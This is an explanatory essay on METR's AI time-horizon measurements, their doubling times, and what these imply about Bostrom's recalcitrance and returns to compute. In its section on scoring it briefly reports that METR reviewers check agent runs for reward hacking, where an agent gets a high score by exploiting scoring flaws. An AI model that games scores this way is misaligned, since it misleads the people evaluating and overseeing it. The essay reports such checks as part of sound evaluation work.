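# What the growth of AI time horizons says about returns to compute

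## The question: is AI progress getting harder for each unit of effort?

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. The model itself typically finishes several times faster, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

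*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over the same years, AI companies multiplied the computing power behind their models. Because both grew quickly, neither trend alone shows whether a given amount of effort produces more or less progress than it used to.

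### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this question its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines came to surpass human intelligence by a wide margin. In one chapter Bostrom asks how long the passage from roughly human-level AI to that point would take, and models it with a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

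Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by quality, so a good researcher's hour counts for more than a poor researcher's. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured as optimization power divided by the rate of improvement. If a laboratory doubles its optimization power and its systems improve no faster than before, recalcitrance has doubled.

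Bostrom cared about recalcitrance because it helps determine how much time people would have to react. A takeoff (his term for the transition to superintelligence) that lasted decades would give people time to train experts, negotiate treaties and test different approaches. If it lasted hours or days, they would have only the preparations they had already made. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise regardless, since promising results attract money and researchers, and a capable enough system starts to help improve itself. After the point he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Each gain then adds to the effort that goes into the next one, and only a rise in recalcitrance could slow the process.

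Two worked cases in the book show how strongly the speed of progress depends on recalcitrance. In one, recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, so it improves at a rate proportional to its own capability and grows exponentially. In the other, people outside the system apply a steady effort and its capability doubles every 18 months. Since the same effort produces ever larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capability. If it keeps falling this way past the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

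*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out a case in which recalcitrance and effort both rise linearly with capability. The rate of improvement, which is effort divided by recalcitrance, then levels off, and there is no explosion. Benthall writes that Bostrom did not mention rising recalcitrance, which is not quite fair. Bostrom's book observes that people often make the easiest improvements first, and compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle goes slowly and the last pieces go quickly again. But it contains no worked case in which rising recalcitrance prevents an explosion.

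Bostrom guessed that recalcitrance might well be low around human level, because a project could buy more computers, let its system absorb the contents of the internet, or find the one missing insight. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists as one step of the argument the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The guide's writer was not persuaded. A comment beneath the guide gives one reason for doubt, which is that whoever builds a human-level system will probably have used up these easy gains on the way there. Developments have supported the comment on this point, since developers train language models on large parts of the internet and spend heavily on hardware well before anything like Bostrom's takeoff.

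Bostrom also thought of extra hardware mainly as a way to run more copies of a system or to run it faster. He thought it was less clear whether extra hardware could improve the quality of a system's thinking. AI companies have since relied on it to do so, training each generation of models with more computation than the last, so Bostrom's question is now largely about returns to computation.

Bostrom's equation can't be used for calculation without units for intelligence, effort and recalcitrance, and Benthall points out that Bostrom gave none. Bostrom himself regarded the equation as qualitative until somebody said how to quantify its terms. The time horizon can serve as a unit for capability, and arithmetic operations as a unit for a large part of the effort, but these may not be the right units. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked how much smarter a computer becomes when its power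 doubles. It could be called twice as smart, because it can compute twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a certain number of days further ahead. Returns to the same added hardware look steady on the first scale and diminishing on the second.

### What counts as compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that computers perform, measured in arithmetic operations. Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model, as software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit its training data. Developers also use compute for experiments that try out new methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) add training and experimental compute together and call the total R&D compute. The total excludes run-time compute, or inference compute, which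 a finished model uses while working on a task.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same performance takes less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a result that took 350 units of training compute one year takes 100 the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 100 units with the newer methods counts as 350 units with the previous year's methods.

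Developing an AI model is roughly like preparing a student for an exam. The student's hours of study correspond to training compute, the hours teachers spend trying out ways to teach the subject to experimental compute, and the time allowed in the exam to run-time compute. Suppose the teachers' trials lead to a textbook from which students learn in one hour what used to take two. That is algorithmic progress, and 100 hours with the new book amount to 200 effective hours with the old one. If the student's marks then go up, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from longer study, the new book or extra time in the exam. Researchers face the same difficulty with AI models.

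Optimization power includes labor as well as compute. People have ideas, write code and choose which experiments to run, and AI systems now do part of that work. Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main model because they assume that compute is what limits progress. Anyone who rejects that assumption has to count labor too, and may get a different figure for recalcitrance.

### Exponential growth, logarithmic scales and power laws

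A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, as in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A series that adds the same amount each time, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, is linear. Exponential growth soon runs off an ordinary chart, so researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

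A power law relates one quantity to another rather than to time. Each time the input is multiplied by a given factor, the output is multiplied by another fixed factor. For example, if quadrupling compute always doubles the horizon, and 1 unit of compute gives a horizon of 1 minute, then 4, 16 and 64 units give horizons of 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The elasticity here is one half, meaning that a 1% rise in compute goes with a rise of about 0.5% in horizon. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity.

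When compute grows exponentially and horizon depends on it through a power law, horizon also grows exponentially, even if each added minute of horizon takes more compute than the last. In the example, the second minute takes 3 units of compute, while the last four minutes take 48 units, or 12 each. A plot of horizon against time would show steady doublings but not the increase in compute per minute.

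### Two records of the same models

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was absent from its training data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow, but it falls slowly, and developers have to multiply compute many times over for a modest drop. Whitfill and colleagues could calculate the training loss of models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with a standard formula that requires only each model's size and amount of training data.

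Horizons, by contrast, have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). The invented figures below show how the same models can improve slowly on loss and quickly on horizon. They assume that each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 11% and makes the horizon ten times longer.

| Compute (units) | Test loss | Time horizon |
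|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 2.67 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2.38 | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 1,000 minutes |

Each row of the table describes a single model, and both columns follow power laws, but the columns suggest opposite conclusions about recalcitrance. It appears to rise in the loss column, where the first improvement, of 0.33, takes 9 extra units of compute and the last, of 0.26, takes 900. In the horizon column, the gains grow from 9 minutes to 900. A reader who saw only the horizons and their dates, and assumed steady effort as in Bostrom's second case, would conclude that recalcitrance was falling.

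Effort has not been constant. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 alongside the horizons of its models, and both grew roughly exponentially at nearly the same rate. Comparing loss with horizon is also somewhat unfair, because studies of loss usually keep the methods fixed and vary the compute, whereas the horizon record since 2019 mixes larger training runs with better methods and more run-time compute. Part of the contrast may come from that mixture rather than from anything specific to horizons.

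The disagreement continued in November 2026, when Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems do all AI research, even if the supply of compute stayed fixed. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages. The last stage, from total research effort to a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, is close to what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. But if most of the speed-up came from AI systems adding to the research labor, progress has become only a little easier. What the acceleration implies about recalcitrance therefore depends on how much effort one thinks went into it.

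The answer also affects ordinary forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues argue that if growth in compute halves, growth in horizons will halve too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows toward the end of the decade, they expect models to reach a one-month horizon in 2033, four years later than the simple trend suggests.

Recalcitrance may be rising, in which case horizons have kept growing at the same pace only because spending grew so fast. It may be constant, so that a unit of effort produces as much improvement now as it did in 2019. Or it may be falling, with each gain making the next one easier, which is the most explosive case in Bostrom's model.

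To choose among these answers, we need to trace how compute translates into longer horizons. We start with how horizons are measured, because errors there affect every later step. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure. We then show how to calculate a figure for recalcitrance from two growth rates. Next we relate errors to horizons. A model that makes fewer fatal mistakes per step can get through a longer task, which may explain why horizons grow fast while loss improves slowly. We then cover the returns to training compute and to run-time compute, followed by the evidence on whether later doublings are easier than earlier ones and on why horizons have grown faster since 2024. Finally, we consider how horizons on benchmarks relate to real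 work.

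## How time horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

A time horizon places an AI model on a scale of how long tasks take people, based on how often the model succeeds at those tasks. An error in either the human times or the model's success rates can make compute look more or less productive than it is.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 varied software tasks that take a person from 1 minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied 7 hard machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a software developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds.

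One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. In a 56-minute task, the model has to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

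Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2, which has a horizon of 2 seconds, would fail almost every HCAST task, and failures alone aren't enough to estimate its horizon. But a SWAA task is a single step, while most HCAST tasks require a series of actions with software tools, and success rates jump at the boundary between the two collections. To check whether combining them distorted the trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend for models from 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks. The result agreed reasonably well with the trend since 2019, although growth was about 20% faster.

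A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### How long the tasks take people

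METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, called baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two times. Times of one hour and four hours therefore give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale because it gives equal weight to a person who takes half as long as usual and one who takes twice as long.

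People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the much shorter SWAA tasks. The average completion times exclude failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues had no human baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they relied on researchers' estimates.

The people whose times set the scale were also new to each problem, so a one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour. METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors, and thinks their times probably overstate how long the same work takes someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

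### From success rates to a horizon

To attempt these tasks, a language model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, and METR now uses six runs.

Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human level. For HCAST this is the score the human baseliners were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. Reviewers check suspicious runs and change the result where necessary.

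Some tasks are close variants of one another, so Kwa and colleagues reduced their weight. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's record.

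When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, the formula also has a simpler form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1. On a 15-minute task the odds are 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 4. The whole curve for this invented agent looks like this:

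| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If a later version reaches a 50% horizon of two hours with the same β, its 80% horizon rises to 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 1 and 0.77.

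The curve fits fairly well. Averaged over all models, the logarithm of human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in success rates between tasks. But the formula assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relax this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### What the number means

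A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks in units of human time. It does not measure how long an AI system can work on its own, although the name suggests that. Agents usually finish sooner than people, partly because they take fewer actions and have less to look up. Even if an agent took 30 hours to solve a problem that takes a person one hour, its success would be evidence only about one-hour tasks.

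The 50% is also easy to misread. An agent's results on tasks at its time horizon fall somewhere between solving the same half every time and having an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

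This affects how much a user gains by letting the agent try again. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Repeated attempts would have helped GPT-5 on only a third of these tasks.

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% reliability. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

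### The trend on the original tasks

To calculate a doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The earliest and latest models alone give a rough estimate. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days.

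The line fitted to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The rough figure is lower because o3 lies above the line. Kwa and colleagues calculated only a 0.6% probability that a model would lie so far above it by chance, an early sign that growth might have sped up. For 80% horizons, the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

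Kwa and colleagues obtained the confidence interval by drawing 10,000 random samples of the task families, tasks and runs, and repeating the calculation on each. Each model's horizon varied a lot between samples, but the horizons tended to move together, rising when a sample had many easy tasks and falling when it had many hard ones. Such shifts move the trend line up or down without changing its slope much, so they trusted the doubling time more than the individual horizons.

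METR kept adding models to the original chart until December 2025, when it had estimates for 33. The doubling time since 2019 was then 196 days. Estimates for recent years alone were lower. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Even this faster growth looked moderate to Greenblatt, who had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then.

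### How new tasks changed the slope

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and corrected 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. Most of the tasks it removed or corrected had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR remeasured 14 models on the new suite. All of them dated from 2023 or later, because the oldest models were no longer available or needed a different scaffold. For the period since 2019, METR therefore combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

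The table lists the doubling times on both suites. The last column converts each into the factor by which horizons would grow in a year.

| Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, as first published | 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4 times |
| Original suite, with later models | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, with later models | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
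| Original suite, with later models | 2024 | 109 days | | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with three older estimates | 2019 | 196 days | | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | | 17 times |

The new tasks did not change the doubling time measured since 2019, but they shortened those measured over more recent periods by about a fifth. METR attributes the change to lower time horizon estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and from 5.4 to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320.

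Two of these models show how strongly such changes can tilt the line. The GPT-4 version with the larger fall came out in November 2023 and GPT-5 followed 21 months later. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long, or four doublings, which makes 5.2 months per doubling. On the new tasks it was 59 times as long, or almost six doublings, at 3.6 months each. Neither model had changed. (These two moved more than most, so the fitted line tilted less.)

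METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this explains little. When METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, three had lower horizons on the new software and two had higher ones. Random variation between runs also played some part. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

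The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Another reasonable selection of tasks could therefore have given a somewhat different doubling time.

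The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time even more. On the 1.1 suite, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89 as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024, whereas steady exponential growth would give about the same figure from any starting year. Part of the fall could be noise, because the shorter periods contain few models. When Kwa and colleagues first looked at 2024 and early 2025 separately, they had only seven leading models and little confidence in the result. Their forecast for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) also depended heavily on the period. The long trend gave a date of about mid-2029, while the faster one gave a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or earlier.

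### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

Longer tasks were meant to leave room for stronger models, but the models caught up within weeks. The tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That same month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks left that the best models could not do.

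Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

A model's horizon is the task length at which its fitted curve crosses 50%, so estimating it well requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks in the data, and small differences in success rate become large differences in horizon. With β equal to 1 in the formula, a model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours, compared with 32 hours at 80% success and 72 hours at 90%.

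If there are 20 such tasks, each one accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. Passing 17 of them instead of 16 then raises a model's horizon from 32 hours to 45. Whether it passes the extra task may depend on luck, or on a mistake in the scoring.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A model with a measured horizon above 16 hours is still clearly stronger than one with a horizon of two hours, but these tasks can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60.

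The lengths of the longest tasks were also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (16%) and used estimates for the rest. In the original, smaller suite, it had measured 6 of 14 (43%).

The likely reason is cost, since each attempt at one of these tasks takes a skilled professional at least a working day. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. At that rate, getting three successful times for one eight-hour task would take about six attempts, or 48 hours of work. Doing this for 26 tasks would take about 1,250 hours, half the time spent on all the baselines in the original study. The total would be higher if some tasks were much longer than eight hours.

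Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the suite became too easy. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra had raised the guess to more than 100 hours on similar tasks, and doubted that METR could make enough new tasks to measure a horizon that long.

It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. A team can divide a month-long software project into pieces and work on them at the same time, which few people could usefully do when debugging one failing test. Cotra suspects that many large projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An agent that could do each piece might then finish the whole project if other agents managed the work, although Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would always succeed. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar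 time a large team needs, which would give a different scale from METR's.

### The November 2026 update

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's next suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to the summary, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

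Doubling times are easy to confuse. METR's original paper found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on the original chart. Four months is close to the doubling time since 2023 on the 1.1 suite. Over two years, horizons grow by a factor of 64 if they double every four months and about 11 if they double every seven.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

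All these estimates treat the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from a few people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation in November 2026 to include this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more.

Allowing for uncertainty in human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is.

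ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error, in which the baseliners as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then correspond to a true horizon of about 5 hours or about 28.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because they depend on ratios between horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. GPT-2's would go from 2 seconds to 4 and o3's from 110 minutes to 220, but o3's horizon would still be 3,300 times as long as GPT-2's. On a logarithmic chart, the line would move up and its slope would stay the same.

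The slope changes only if the error is different for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Annotators estimated how long the problems would take humans, and their estimates for the easiest ones seem to have been too low compared with the times of METR's contractors. This made the horizons of weaker models too short and growth look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

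METR's baselines could have an error in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would take a typical baseliner more time than METR recorded. Recent models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

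This effect is larger for estimates of recent growth than for the long-run trend. Suppose that METR's times for short tasks are right, but that its eight-hour tasks would take a typical baseliner 12 hours. A measured rise from 1 minute to 8 hours, or 8.9 doublings, would really be a rise to 12 hours, or 9.5 doublings, so the doubling time would be 6% shorter. For a measured rise from 1 hour to 8 hours, the number of doublings would increase from 3 to 3.6, and the doubling time would be 16% shorter. Estimates for recent years also depend more on the long tasks, few of which have measured human times.

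## Turning growth rates into a verdict on recalcitrance

To calculate recalcitrance from a doubling time, we also need the growth rate of effort and a unit of capability. Different units can give opposite answers from the same data.

### Three ways to count capability

Let H be the time horizon of the best models and P the optimization power behind them, and suppose that both grow exponentially:

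H = H₀ × e^(gt)

P = P₀ × e^(pt)

Here t is time in years, H₀ and P₀ are the starting values, and g and p are continuous growth rates. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. A horizon that doubles every 196 days (0.537 years) has a g of 1.29, so it grows by a factor of e^1.29, or about 3.6, each year. Exponential growth is a fair assumption for models released up to March 2025, because METR found that an exponential curve fits their horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

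Bostrom's recalcitrance, R, is P divided by the rate of improvement. Suppose first that capability is the horizon itself, so that a model with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. The rate of improvement is then the slope of H, which equals g × H, and

R = P ÷ (g × H) = constant × e^((p − g)t)

If effort grows faster than horizons, the exponent is positive and recalcitrance rises. Recalcitrance stays constant if the two grow at the same rate, and it falls if horizons grow faster.

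Capability could also be the logarithm of the horizon. Every doubling then counts as the same amount of progress, whether it takes the horizon from 1 minute to 2 or from 10 hours to 20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, takes this logarithm in an analysis of whether progress has accelerated, because it puts horizons on a roughly linear scale. The rate of improvement is now simply g, so

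R = P ÷ g = constant × e^(pt)

For any constant horizon growth rate g, recalcitrance rises exactly as fast as effort. A higher g makes recalcitrance lower at every date but doesn't stop it from rising. It would stop rising only if g kept growing as fast as effort, which would mean superexponential growth in horizons.

A third option is to count both effort and horizon in doublings. Recalcitrance is then p ÷ g, the number of doublings of effort that go with one doubling of the horizon, and it stays constant as long as both trends hold. Its inverse, g ÷ p, is the historical elasticity. If capability is instead counted in hours of horizon, recalcitrance falls when this elasticity is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

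The invented figures below show all three results for an elasticity of 1.2, which means that each doubling of the horizon takes 1.78 times as much compute as the one before.

| Horizon | Compute (units) | Extra compute for this doubling | Extra compute per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | | |
| 2 hours | 178 | 78 | 78 |
| 4 hours | 317 | 139 | 70 |
| 8 hours | 565 | 248 | 62 |

Under steady growth, the extra compute per unit of capability is proportional to Bostrom's recalcitrance, R. This extra compute falls from 78 to 62 units per hour of horizon but rises from 78 to 248 units per doubling of the horizon. Each doubling multiplies total compute by the same factor, 1.78. All three descriptions are correct, and more data on the same trend would not reconcile them.

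### Training compute as the measure of effort

Training compute has the most complete record of any measure of effort. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The total increase is about 10,000-fold. Earlier estimates were four to five times a year, so the table below also includes 4.5.

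The elasticity, g ÷ p, equals the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of horizons. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles every 5.2 months, or 157 days. If horizons double every 196 days, the elasticity is 157 ÷ 196, or 0.80.

| Horizon trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Elasticity if compute grows 4.5 times a year | Elasticity if compute grows 5 times a year |
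|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times | 1.54 | 1.44 |

If capability is measured in hours, the long trend implies that recalcitrance is rising. Effort grew 5 times a year and horizons 3.6 times, so each added hour of horizon took 37% more effort than the year before. But the trend since 2023 on the newer tasks implies that recalcitrance fell by about 28% a year, and the trend since 2024 implies that it halved every year.

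On the logarithmic scale, recalcitrance grows fivefold each year in every row. When the doubling time drops from 196 days to 131, g rises by half and recalcitrance falls by a third, but three months of growth in compute cancel that. Scores on the ECI give a similar result. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length before answering, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that do. If each point counts equally, that change offset about six months of growth in compute.

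The reversal on the hours scale holds across Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute, which is 4 to 6 times a year, or doubling times between 183 and 141 days. The 196-day trend is slower than this whole range, and the 131-day trend is faster. ErnestScribbler's adjustments to human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, which would not be enough to move either trend across the 157-day line.

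The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. For models since 2023, the elasticity is 0.95 on METR's original tasks and 1.20 on the revised ones. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time on the revised tasks, 107 to 161 days, also includes 157 days, at which the elasticity would be 1. The data since 2023 therefore suggest but don't establish that recalcitrance is falling on this scale.

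The periods don't quite match, either. Epoch AI's figure is an average since 2020, so if growth in training compute has also sped up, the recent elasticities in the table are too high. Training compute would have had to grow 6.9-fold a year since 2023, or about 10-fold a year since 2024, to keep pace with horizons. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed models are limited after early 2025. But it estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, with no sign of such a jump. This evidence is only indirect, because a company can put a growing share of its chips into a single training run.

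### Other measures of effort

Training compute is a convenient measure of optimization power, but Bostrom's concept is broader. Replacing training compute with another data series can change the verdict on recalcitrance as much as measuring horizon growth over a different period.

Effort can also be measured in money. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than the growth in compute, partly because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Measuring effort by cost instead of compute raises the elasticity on the long trend from 0.80 to 1.03, so each added hour of horizon has taken more and more computation but roughly the same amount of money. The difference comes from the work of chip designers, and the cost series leaves out most of their growing contribution. Cost is therefore an appropriate measure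 for a question about an AI company's budget, but not for one about how much work society as a whole puts into AI.

R&D compute comes closer to Bostrom's meaning, because it includes the experiments behind new methods. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

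R&D compute and training compute give the same elasticity only if that share stays the same, because only then do they grow at the same rate. If final runs fell from 20% of R&D compute to 10% over two years while training compute grew by a factor of 5 a year, R&D compute would have grown by a factor of 7.1 a year, and the elasticity for the 131-day trend would drop from 1.20 to 0.99. Denain and Wu's figures cover about one year for each company, which is too short to show whether the share is changing. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs' share of the computation may differ from their share of spending.

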